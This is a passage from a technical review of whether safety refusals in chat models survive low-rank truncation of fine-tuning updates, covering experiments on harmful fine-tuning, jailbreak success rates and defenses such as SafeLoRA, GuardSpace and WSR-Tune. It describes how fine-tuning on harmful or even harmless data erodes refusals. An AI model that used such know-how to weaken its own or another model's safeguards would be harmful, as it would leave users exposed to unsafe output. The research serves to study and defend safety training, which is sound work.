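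Sun and Troitskii trained all the weights of three chat models on each dataset, with three random seeds. The starting model was the finished chat model, not the pretrained one. They then truncated the update of every weight matrix, keeping between 90% and 5% of its singular directions. Their test sets gave equal weight to a majority group, where the shortcut works, and a minority group, where it fails. The measure of bias is the gap in accuracy between the two:

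$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{majority}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{minority}}$$

The table gives the largest reduction in this gap with an accuracy loss of less than two points. The share of directions kept is in parentheses.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 68% (20%) | 60% (5%) | 42% (20%) |
| QQP | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) | 45% (5%) |
| FEVER | 42% (20%) | 44% (10%) | 34% (15%) |
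| MNLI | 41% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 23% (10%) |

These are best cases, because Sun and Troitskii picked the share for each model and dataset after measuring the results. (Their abstract gives a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments, but 68% is only about threefold.)

A model's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the majority group and 70% of the minority group, so its balanced accuracy is 80% and its gap is 20 points. If truncation changes these figures to 83% and 77%, balanced accuracy is still 80% and the gap has shrunk by 70%, but the model now gets seven more of every hundred majority examples wrong. A safety score that pools plain and borderline requests could hide a similar change.

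### Whether the order of the directions matters

To explain their result, Sun and Troitskii propose that inputs relevant to the task lie mostly along the first input singular directions of the update, $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and inputs that trigger the shortcut lie mostly along the later ones. Truncation would then remove the response to the shortcut and keep the response to the task. Nobody could have found the shortcut from the singular values alone, since these looked nearly the same for every dataset.

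Truncation's effect on the shortcut depends on which directions remain as well as how many. Two controls replaced the $k$ largest directions (top-k) with the $k$ smallest (bottom-k) or with $k$ picked at random (random-k). On CivilComments, bottom-k destroyed accuracy faster than it closed the gap, and random-k fell between bottom-k and top-k. LoRA did not reproduce the effect of truncation either, leaving a larger gap at the same accuracy.

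The bottom-k control has a weakness because the $k$ smallest directions hold much less energy than the $k$ largest, which leaves a bottom-k model much closer to the starting model. Its accuracy on the new task should fall sooner even if the task and the shortcut are spread evenly over all the directions. A fairer comparison would shrink every direction by the same factor $c$, giving $W_{\text{start}} + c\,\Delta W$.

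Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, compared truncation with uniform shrinking in a different experiment. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Both methods kept about 97% of the fine-tuned score on the trained task. On the other benchmarks, truncation kept 73% of the gains from fine-tuning and repaired 81% of the losses, while uniform shrinking kept 56% and repaired 76%. These results suggest that the order of the directions is related to behavior, although Abro and Tahir did not measure shortcuts.

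Sun and Troitskii also built a case in which the shortcut was the only thing to learn. They put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review in a training set. The chat model already classified about 88% of reviews correctly and ignored the marker, but after fine-tuning it relied on the marker. On a test set where half the positive and half the negative reviews carried the marker, accuracy fell to 51% and the gap reached 83 points. Truncating the update to 5% of its directions raised accuracy to 87% and reduced the gap to about 4 points. Any method that shrinks the update would eventually do this, so the result is weak support for their explanation.

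Where a behavior ranks among an update's directions may depend on what else the update contains. Keeping 20% of the directions in Qwen2.5-0.5B closed 68% of the gap on CivilComments but only about 24% in the marker case, where nothing competed with the shortcut. So the three to six directions that restored refusal in Perin and colleagues' updates might not be enough when an update also teaches other skills.

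Sun and Troitskii do not claim to know how much of each reduction came from selectively removing the shortcut and how much came from moving the whole model back toward its starting point. Separating the two effects would require testing the singular directions themselves, which they leave to future work.

### From shortcuts to refusals

Their working hypothesis is that broad, consistent patterns fill the top directions during fine-tuning, while weaker and less consistent ones settle in the tail. A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. In one step of plain gradient descent, each example adds a rank-1 term to the weight update. Suppose 9,500 examples are plainly harmful requests that all contribute the same term $ab^\top$, and 500 examples teach a finer distinction through another term $cd^\top$. If all four vectors have length 1, with $a$ at right angles to $c$ and $b$ at right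 angles to $d$, the update at learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\eta\,(9{,}500\, ab^\top + 500\, cd^\top)$$

This is already a singular value decomposition. The finer distinction's singular value is 1/19 of the common pattern's, so it has 1/361 of the energy. If the terms from the 500 examples were instead at right angles to one another, they would produce 500 singular values, each 1/9,500 as large as the top one.

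Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly. An example contributes less to each update once the model handles it well, so easy, common examples have less effect in later steps while difficult ones continue to change the weights. A rare distinction could therefore affect the weights much more than its share of the data would suggest.

Plain refusals follow a common, consistent pattern. The requests are openly harmful, and the replies often start with the same few words. Borderline requests are more varied, and the right response depends on the details of each case. For example, a programmer asks how to kill a process, a nurse asks what dose of a drug is lethal, or a novelist asks how a character might poison someone.

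If the directions that handle those details lie in the tail, a truncated model would still refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but it would judge borderline requests less accurately. It might refuse the nurse, or it might help someone who describes a real plan as fiction. A test of only openly harmful requests would not detect either mistake.

The claim that the discarded tail carries safety behavior is a conjecture. Sun and Troitskii tested only classification and measured no safety behavior, but they note that truncation could also remove desirable behaviors, including safety alignment, if these are separable in the same way.

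The analogy with shortcuts could also suggest the opposite. "Refuse anything that mentions a weapon" is a shortcut, because it works on most harmful requests but fails on harmless ones that look similar. If truncation weakens shortcuts, it might reduce needless refusals and leave the better judgment in place. The outcome would depend on whether the crude rule or the finer distinction was the stronger pattern in training.

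Studies of activations give the conjecture some support, though none truncated a weight update. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction could induce or suppress safety refusals in two chat models, but that five directions were not enough to control refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction told the model to decline every request. Plain safety refusal therefore looks unusually simple. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found one dominant refusal direction and several weaker ones after safety training. When they removed one of the weaker directions, the model lost only its refusals of one kind of disguised request.

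A result in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* complicates this. Erasing the safety refusal direction removed needless refusals of harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones. Refusals for other reasons, such as a question with a missing premise, continued at a rate of about 30% to 50%. Borderline judgments may therefore share the leading direction with plain refusals. But erasing a direction that both use to produce a refusal doesn't show how many directions are needed to determine when the model refuses.

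### Why one rank may not suit every layer

Even if the tail matters, it may begin at different ranks in different matrices. *LSSF* restores refusals by adding part of a safety update back to a damaged model, and it sets the rank for each matrix separately using a measure called safety singular value entropy.

The method runs 128 harmful requests, paired with refusals, through a safe chat model and records the outputs of each weight matrix. It standardizes these outputs and takes their singular value decomposition. If $p_i$ is again the energy share of direction $i$, and there are $n$ directions in all, the entropy of the first $r$ is

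$$H_r = -\sum_{i=1}^{r} p_i \log p_i$$

The method keeps the smallest $r$ for which $H_r / H_n > \eta$, where $\eta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1, not a learning rate.

Suppose the outputs of one matrix have a top direction with 50% of the energy and ten more with 5% each. The top direction supplies only 19% of the entropy, so an entropy threshold of 0.8 keeps nine directions, while a rule that kept 80% of the energy would need only seven. If another matrix spreads its energy equally over 100 directions, the same entropy threshold keeps 81 of them. Cutting both to rank 9 would meet the threshold for the first but keep only 9% of the second's energy, and cutting both to rank 81 would save little space.

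Real matrices also differ a lot in the share of their full rank they need. In the attention blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, the query matrices needed the smallest share in the early layers, and the output matrices needed the smallest share in the deeper ones. Even within layer 15, the query and value matrices needed very different shares. A uniform cut could therefore remove much more of the response to harmful requests from some matrices than from others.

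As *LSSF* raised the threshold, the repaired model's refusal rate on harmful requests also rose gradually, approaching 100% only above 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, the method could reach nearly the same rate by giving the leading directions extra weight. So the weaker directions may contribute to refusal mainly by making the safety update stronger, which strengthening the leading directions can also do. The test measured only refusal of harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the extra weight would also preserve borderline judgments.

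A matrix's outputs on harmful requests also reflect grammar, topic and everything else the model processes in a sentence. The entropy of those outputs is a reason to doubt that every matrix should get the same rank, but an engineer can't simply use the entropy values to decide where to truncate an update.

Sun and Troitskii found similarly uneven effects when they truncated only part of a network. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, truncating just the MLP blocks or just the second half of the layers produced much of the bias reduction on CivilComments, but in Qwen2.5-7B, no single part had this effect. Engineers may therefore have to search for a good allocation of ranks for each model.

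### When losing the tail improves a model

One objection is that the lost behavior was unwanted. Sun and Troitskii made their classifiers fairer by truncating them. Abro and Tahir go further and treat the tail as noise that accumulates because training uses small random batches of examples. They set the cutoff using a result from random-matrix theory that predicts the size of the singular values of pure noise. For a square matrix, they discard every singular value below about 2.86 times the median. In one matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, this left 30 of 3,072 directions.

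Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 93.0% to 1.1%, and truncating the update recovered 88% of the lost accuracy.

Truncation often repaired refusals too. The table gives Abro and Tahir's results for the starting chat model, the fine-tuned model and the truncated model, in that order. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-looking XSTest requests that the model does not fully answer. It is the closest measure here to a test of borderline judgment.

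| Model and training data | Refusal of harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Winogrande (pronouns) | 96.0 → 81.0 → 94.5% | 2.8 → 0.8 → 1.2% |
| Qwen, WikiQA (factual questions) | 97.0 → 100.0 → 97.0% | 2.8 → 15.6 → 4.0% |
| Qwen, MedQA (medical questions) | 95.0 → 99.5 → 91.5% | 2.0 → 4.4 → 1.2% |
| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0 → 75.5 → 84.0% | 8.0 → 3.6 → 5.6% |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5 → 84.5 → 87.5% | 7.6 → 4.4 → 6.8% |
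| Llama, MedQA | 87.5 → 79.0 → 84.0% | 7.6 → 4.0 → 5.2% |

In the four cases where fine-tuning had weakened refusal, truncation recovered 59% to 100% of the loss. With Qwen and WikiQA, it also removed most of the needless refusals, which is consistent with truncation weakening a crude rule. But these updates all start from chat models that already had safety training, so shrinking the updates in any way tends to bring refusals back.

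Qwen's results on MedQA show that truncation can reduce refusal even when the starting model is safe. Fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 95.0% to 99.5%, and truncation then lowered it to 91.5%. The 3.5-point difference from the starting model could be chance, but the eight-point drop from the fine-tuned model is less likely to be. Over-refusal also fell, so the truncated model was more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests.

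An update that taught safety gives better support for the reply. *LSSF* also fine-tuned all the weights of the Llama-3.1-8B chat model on examples of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68 to 20, and the score for following instructions fell from 82 to 35. Adding only a low-rank part of the update to the original chat model gave the same 98% refusal rate and kept the other two scores at their original levels. The discarded part had therefore caused the damage and was not needed for refusal on this test. But the method chose which directions to keep using harmful requests, and truncating by size alone might not separate the damage from the refusal behavior as well.

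Abro and Tahir acknowledge that their method, which truncates by size, deletes weak directions regardless of what they do, and that it can fail when a useful change is spread over many of them. Their results show signs of this. The truncated models kept an average of 80% of the gain on other benchmarks that fine-tuning had improved by 20 to 40 points, but only 66% where the improvement was 3 to 10 points, though small gains are harder to measure. An engineer who checked only the task the model was trained on would have seen a loss of about 3% and missed the loss of about a quarter of the gains on other benchmarks.

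## The case that no direction belongs to safety alone

The two previous views place safety in particular parts of the weight update, either in its leading directions or partly in its tail. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question whether any part of the update is specific to safety. They found that the leading directions of a safety update amplify whatever a model learns next, whether mathematics or harmful behavior. They conclude that no linear subspace, meaning the set of all vectors that can be built from a chosen group of directions, captures safety alone.

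The finding matters most to developers who want to protect refusals during later training by preventing changes along a few directions. It bears less directly on compression, because a single direction can contribute to both refusal and other skills.

### Later training along the alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues used the pretrained and chat versions of five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The chat weights minus the pretrained weights give an alignment update, $\Delta_A$. From the first $k$ output directions of this update, the columns of $U_k$, they built two projections:

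$$P_k = U_k U_k^\top, \qquad P_k^\perp = I - P_k$$

They then fine-tuned each chat model further and measured the new update, $\Delta_T$, from the chat model. The parallel projection keeps only the part of the new update that writes along the top alignment directions. The orthogonal projection removes that part and keeps the rest:

$$W_{\text{parallel}} = W_{\text{chat}} + P_k \Delta_T, \qquad W_{\text{orthogonal}} = W_{\text{chat}} + P_k^\perp \Delta_T$$

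The energy-kept ratio is the share of the new update's energy that survives the parallel projection:

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\lVert P_k \Delta_T \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta_T \rVert_F^2}$$

The team varied $k$ from 1% to 99% of the full rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, even 1% is 40 directions, far more than the three to six that restored refusal in LoX.

In the first experiment, one copy of each chat model trained on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset. GSM8K accuracy measured usefulness. Harmfulness was the average score, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o mini gave to answers to AdvBench requests. One control replaced the top alignment directions with $k$ random singular directions of the same update, and the other used the leading directions of a random matrix.

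The energy-kept ratio grew in proportion to $k$ and was the same for mathematics, harmful training and both controls. New training therefore did not concentrate on the directions that alignment had changed most.

The effect on behavior did depend on which directions the projection kept. The table shows how much of the full update's effect remained when the projection kept a quarter of them, calculated from the scores Ponkshe and colleagues report.

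| Model | Mathematics gain, top directions | Mathematics gain, random directions | Harmfulness rise, top directions | Harmfulness rise, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues interpret this as symmetry. In their view, the top alignment directions strongly affect any behavior, so they show where the model is sensitive to change and are not specific to safety.

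The evidence that the top directions are more potent than random ones is stronger for harmfulness than for mathematics. Harmful training had more effect along the top directions in all five models. In the three largest models, the mathematics scores for top and random directions differed by only one point of accuracy, and in Qwen2.5-7B the random directions did better. When the projection kept three quarters of the directions, however, the top ones led by three points in Qwen2.5-3B and two in Qwen2.5-7B. In larger models, the top directions may matter more to safety than to mathematics, though they clearly aren't exclusive to safety.

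The experiment also offers evidence about why fine-tuning weakens refusals. Perin and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning counteracts the top few directions of the safety update. When the parallel projection kept 1% of the directions in Llama-2-7B, harmful training raised the harmfulness score only from 1.74 to 1.81, compared with 3.41 for the full update. Most of the damage must have needed directions outside that 1%. However, the two alignment updates were very different, because Perin and colleagues used only DPO, while Llama-2-7B's chat version came from a much longer process.

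A theorem in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In a model with billions of weights, an update in a random direction has almost no overlap with any small, fixed subspace. If safety occupied such a subspace and fine-tuning updates were effectively random, narrow fine-tuning would leave safety intact. Since fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

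### Filtering out the harm

A developer who lets customers fine-tune a model may receive data that is mostly useful but partly harmful. If harmful training works by reversing the alignment update, removing the top alignment directions from the new update should block the harm and preserve the useful learning.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested this with a training set of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. As they removed more of the top alignment directions, mathematics accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing these directions was worse than removing random ones, because it reduced accuracy faster while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

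According to its caption, the table for this experiment covers the opposite operation, keeping the top directions, but it shows the same pattern. The mixed data raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. With the top half of the directions, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness was 1.69. With a random half, accuracy was 64% and harmfulness was 1.62. A successful filter would have left accuracy near 73% and harmfulness near 1.47.

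The team checked whether the projections had broken the models. In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about one point, and refusals of harmless XSTest requests stayed below about 6%. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B also did not separate safety from learning, and neither did replacing the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B with one the team had trained for safety using DPO.

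They also tried to isolate safety by fine-tuning pretrained models on only the safe answers in BeaverTails. The results are weak evidence about safety directions because the training did little to make the models safe. The Llama-2-7B version scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the pretrained model and 1.74 for the chat model.

Ponkshe and colleagues describe a strict trade-off for their filter, in which safety improves only with a proportional loss of usefulness, but other repairs avoid it. Zhang and colleagues, who repaired damaged models by training them on one refusal, also tested this method on a Llama-3.1-8B model that had been trained on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The repair lowered the attack success rate from 96.7% to 0%, while the score on database queries fell only from 97.3 to 97.1.

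The two results are compatible. A projection can only keep or delete what an update writes along a direction. But training can change the size or sign of the response to some inputs without changing the response to others, even when both responses use the same direction.

### Do safety updates resemble one another?

The top alignment directions might simply be the wrong place to look. To search more broadly, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the leading directions of different updates. For each of two updates, they kept the smallest number of output directions that held a chosen share of the energy. Call these sets $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions. Their mode subspace overlap is

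$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The overlap is 0 when the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. If two sets of ten directions share three and are otherwise at right angles, the overlap is 0.3. Two random sets of ten directions in a 1,000-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $10/1{,}000 = 0.01$.

If there were a common safety subspace, harmful fine-tuning and the reverse of alignment should overlap heavily, because both make a model less safe. All the pairs of updates overlapped more than they would by chance, but the harmful and alignment updates were never the pair with the largest overlap in any layer of any model. In the chat models, harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. In the models trained on safe BeaverTails answers, the safety update overlapped most with mathematics training, even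 though the harmful answers came from the same dataset as the safe ones.

Part of the chat-model result may come from how the updates were trained. The mathematics and harmful updates both start from the chat model and use the same short training recipe, while the alignment update comes from the developer's much longer training. A shared recipe could produce similar leading directions regardless of the data. The result from the BeaverTails models is harder to explain this way, but those models were barely safe.

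The fourth experiment made the same comparison for activations. The team ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and recorded the residual stream at the last generated token. If harmful prompts occupied their own region, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set, but in some models they did not.

This is compatible with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. The overlap measure compares only the directions with the most energy, and a direction with little energy can still determine whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions can control refusal in a given model, and dispute only that the directions form a stable subspace that someone could edit without affecting anything else.

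### Sufficient directions and exclusive directions

Truncation preserves refusal if the retained directions are sufficient for it, even if they are not exclusive to safety. Perin and colleagues tested whether a set of directions is sufficient, meaning that a model with only that part of the safety update refuses as well as the full model. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether a set of directions is exclusive, meaning that changing the weights along those directions affects only safety.

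Perin and colleagues truncated the safety update itself, while Ponkshe and colleagues left the alignment update whole and projected only the later update. At $k=0$, Ponkshe and colleagues' model is therefore the original chat model, with all its refusals. No setting of their experiment could show the effect of truncating the alignment update.

A small example shows how directions can be sufficient without being exclusive. Let $a$ be the input pattern of harmful requests and $b$ that of mathematics problems, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose that training teaches the model to respond to each by writing along the same output direction $u$:

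$$\Delta W = u a^\top + u b^\top = u\,(a+b)^\top$$

Refusal and mathematics share the output direction $u$, so this update has rank 1, and truncating it to one direction loses nothing from either. But a filter that removes $u$ from the output deletes both responses, because $(I - uu^\top)\Delta W = 0$.

The result is therefore stronger evidence against defenses that filter a safety subspace than against the claim that truncation preserves refusal. If anything, it slightly supports that claim, since the largest alignment directions affected harmfulness more than random directions with the same energy. But it gives no reason to expect that those directions are enough for refusal, and the model's skills might depend on directions that refusal does not.

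If safety had exclusive directions, an engineer could store them at full precision and compress everything else. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that this would work. The researchers used ten datasets of harmful requests to locate the parts of a model that matter most for safety, then divided the number of parts that all ten selections shared by the number that appeared in any of them. For neurons in Llama-2-7B's chat version, this ratio was 0.62. It fell to 0.16 after the researchers removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests.

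The parts that appeared specific to safety depended heavily on which harmful requests the team used to find them, although ten-way agreement is a demanding test and even 0.16 is well above chance. The study examined individual weights and neurons of whole models, along with weights in LoRA updates, so it doesn't show whether singular directions of an alignment update would be more stable.

### Defenses that report a separation

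Several defenses depend on separating safety from other learning, and some work well. SafeLoRA is the closest to the approach Ponkshe and colleagues criticize. It treats the difference between the chat and pretrained weights as a safety subspace and projects a new LoRA update onto it wherever the update and its projection differ too much.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compares SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA. The table gives accuracy on the trained task and the share of responses to harmful requests that Llama Guard labeled harmful. For LoRA, the researchers chose the most accurate version of each model, and for SafeLoRA the table shows the safest version.

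| Model and training data | LoRA | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science questions | 74.1%, 3.6% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 72.8%, 8.5% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 77.7%, 5.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

The Llama results fit the predicted trade-off, but one Qwen model improved on both measures and the other got worse on both. The trade-off isn't strict even for Llama. The most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8% on GSM8K, less than a point below ordinary LoRA, with a harmful share of 3.2%. Projection onto the alignment update can help, but its effect varies too much to be evidence of a subspace specific to safety.

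Null-space defenses have stronger results, and they separate inputs instead of outputs. GuardSpace, the method that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, runs several hundred harmful prompts through a chat model and records the inputs $X$ to each weight matrix. It then finds the directions that these inputs do not use and builds a projection $P$ onto them. Training may change the weights only through this projection, so the response to the recorded inputs stays the same:

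$$(W + BAP)\,X = WX \qquad \text{because} \qquad PX = 0$$

In the example above, this is the difference between filtering $u$ and filtering $a$. Multiplying the update on the right by $I - aa^\top$ removes the new response to harmful requests and keeps the one to mathematics, leaving $ub^\top$. Ponkshe and colleagues applied their projections on the left, so they could not have found this separation.

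GuardSpace addresses nearly the same problem as their filter. When 20% of the training data was harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K with ordinary LoRA gave unsafe responses to 60.0% of malicious prompts. With GuardSpace, it did so for 2.4%, the same as before training, and its accuracy was 24.4%, compared with 24.6% for LoRA.

The method also starts training from the components of each weight matrix that matter least for harmful prompts, but this step contributed little. In a test with 10% harmful data, the unsafe share was 3.6% with the full method, 5.2% without this starting point and 52.0% without the projection. The unsafe share was 24.8% when the projection used 120 example prompts, and it settled at around 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

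The guarantee covers only the recorded inputs. Keeping it exact also leaves nothing to train once the prompts contain enough different tokens to use every input direction. A few hundred prompts could easily do this in a matrix with 4,096 inputs, so a working version probably has to ignore directions that harmful prompts use only slightly.

WSR-Tune starts from the premise that safety and other skills are entangled, and aims to make the entanglement easier to manage. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) collect a layer's inputs on harmful requests paired with safe refusals. The main directions of these inputs form the columns of an orthogonal matrix $U$. They rewrite the layer's weights in these coordinates as $\widetilde W = WU$, freeze the 10% of entries that most affect refusal, and train the rest.

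Fully fine-tuning Llama-2-7B's chat version on GSM8K gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 20.8% over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, with an accuracy of 41.2%. Freezing the most important weights in the usual coordinates lowered ASR to 9.2% and accuracy to 40.4%. WSR-Tune lowered them further, to 6.9% and 39.0%. Most of the safety benefit therefore came from choosing which weights to freeze, while WSR-Tune's new coordinates added a smaller improvement and slightly reduced accuracy.

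Kim and colleagues also measured how selective the protection was. In the usual coordinates, the frozen weights covered 32% of the input energy on new safety examples and 29% on mathematics problems. In the new coordinates, they covered 53% and 36%. Protection became more specific to safety, but the protected directions still carried more than a third of the input energy on mathematics problems. Like GuardSpace, WSR-Tune needs only enough unprotected directions to learn the new task, and those directions can also play a part in safety.

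Other methods impose a separation between safety and general abilities during safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes from each safety gradient the part that lies along gradients for general abilities. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) aims for a safety update $\Delta W$ that has no effect on a set $K$ of recorded inputs from general tasks, so that $\Delta W K = 0$.

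If an update met this condition exactly, truncating it to any rank would leave the model's response to the general inputs unchanged. Multiplying $\Delta W K = 0$ on the left by $u_i^\top$ gives $\sigma_i v_i^\top K = 0$, so every right singular vector $v_i$ with a nonzero singular value is orthogonal to those inputs. An engineer who tested only general abilities would see no loss even at rank 0, which removes all of the safety training.

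## Whether one low-rank solution means any update can be truncated

Xue and Mirzasoleiman made models refuse harmful requests with LoRA updates of rank 1. This does not establish that safety needs very few dimensions, or that an engineer can cut any safety update to low rank. *PHLoRA* (2025) describes a tool that truncates an update and stores the result in the same form as a LoRA update.

LoRA's success shows only that some low-rank update works. Full fine-tuning may reach a different solution that stops working when truncated. Whether it does depends on what "few dimensions" means, how the energy of real updates is spread, and how LoRA updates differ from full ones.

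### How few coordinates fine-tuning needs

The idea of counting the dimensions a task needs comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They start with a toy problem that has 1,000 adjustable numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. This puts only ten constraints on the numbers, so from any solution there are 990 independent directions in which they can change without breaking it. If a model has $D$ weights and its solutions form a set of dimension $s$, the intrinsic dimension is

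$$d_{\text{int}} = D - s$$

which is $1{,}000 - 990 = 10$ here.

Nobody can calculate $s$ for a real neural network, so Li and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension by experiment. They froze the initial weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short list of $d$ numbers, $z$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here $P$ is a fixed random $D \times d$ matrix that turns the short list of $d$ coordinates into a change to every weight. They raised $d$ until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. A network with 199,210 weights that recognized handwritten digits needed only about 750 coordinates.

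*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models, with the pretrained weights as $\theta_0$. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed 207 coordinates to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases (MRPC) and 774 to judge whether two questions meant the same thing (QQP). The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same tasks. Larger models generally needed fewer coordinates, as did models with more pretraining. Inspired by these results, Hu and colleagues designed LoRA on the hypothesis that weight updates also have a low "intrinsic rank".

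The number of coordinates needed depends heavily on the 90% threshold. When Li and colleagues required performance as good as ordinary training, the number varied widely and could come close to the total number of weights. For safety, 90% would be a poor standard. If a fully trained model refuses 99% of harmful requests, a model that refuses 89.1% meets the threshold, though it fails to refuse nearly eleven times as many.

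The estimate also depends on how well the training works. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) uses a similar procedure and notes that its estimate changes with the chosen tolerance and optimizer, and is not the true intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues expect the true value to be much lower than their estimate, because searching a random subspace is a crude way to find solutions. None of these experiments measured refusal, and the language models were classifiers that are small by today's standards.

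### Why few coordinates do not mean low rank

An update can have one trainable coordinate and still have full rank. Let $R$ be a fixed 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random numbers, and let training adjust only a single number $t$:

$$\Delta W = tR$$

Anyone who knows how to regenerate $R$ can store this update as one number. But a random matrix almost always has full rank, and its energy is spread over thousands of directions. A rank-16 truncation of $\Delta W$ would take far more storage and keep less than 2% of the energy.

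The intrinsic-dimension experiments worked in much the same way. Each coordinate in $z$ changed a weight matrix by a multiple of a different random matrix, so the complete change was

$$\Delta W = z_1R_1 + z_2R_2 + \dots + z_dR_d$$

With a dense random projection, this sum also has full rank in practice. (A dense $P$ with 1,000 columns would have taken 1.42 terabytes for RoBERTa-Large, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured substitute that takes much less computation.) The experiments that made low-dimensional fine-tuning famous therefore provide no examples of low-rank updates.

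A low-rank update can still take many coordinates to specify. A rank-1 update of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is one column times one row, with 4,096 numbers in each. Multiplying the column by any nonzero number and dividing the row by it leaves the product unchanged, so the update has 8,191 degrees of freedom rather than 8,192. That is more than BERT-Base needed for either task, and it covers only one matrix.

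Even when a rank-1 solution exists, ordinary training may not find it. Suppose the only requirement is that the diagonal entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 update sum to 1. This is a single constraint, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Let the loss be the squared error of that sum:

$$L(\Delta W) = (\operatorname{tr}\Delta W - 1)^2$$

LoRA solves this at rank 1 by finding a column $b$ and a row $a^\top$ with $a \cdot b = 1$. Full training with plain gradient descent from zero gives a very different answer. The gradient is the same for every diagonal entry and zero everywhere else, so training raises all the diagonal entries together and ends at

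$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{4{,}096}\, I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. All 4,096 singular values of this update are equal. Truncating it to rank 16 leaves a sum of 16/4,096, or 0.4% of what the task requires. The task has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a perfect rank-1 solution, yet truncating the fully trained update destroys almost all of its effect.

Language models are far more complicated than this example, and their updates do have some dominant directions. But it shows that the inference from LoRA to truncation can fail completely, so we need to look at the updates that full fine-tuning produces.

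### How full fine-tuning spreads its energy

Liu and colleagues think full updates have fairly high rank. They base this on one 4,096 × 4,096 update from Vicuna-7B v1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2-7B. The share of the update's energy in its first $k$ directions rose slowly as $k$ increased. Their approximations of the Llama 2 chat update with 16 or 128 directions lost some of its skills.

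Sun and Troitskii measured the updates in their three fully fine-tuned chat models, averaging the singular values over four MLP layers. Keeping 90% of the energy required about 73% to 78% of the directions. Compression is hardly worthwhile at that rank, since storing three quarters of the directions in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 by 18,944 MLP matrices would save only about a tenth of the space.

These figures are close to what pure noise would give. The MLP matrices of these models are five to six times as long as they are wide, and random-matrix theory implies that a random matrix of that shape needs about 79% of its directions to hold 90% of its energy. Altaf's measurements suggest that updates differ from noise mainly in their strongest directions.

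The many weak directions may be noise, as Abro and Tahir suppose, or they may be many small, useful changes. Both could produce the same singular values, so those values don't show whether truncation is safe. In Perin and colleagues' largest Llama update, six directions restored refusal though they held only a small share of the update's energy.

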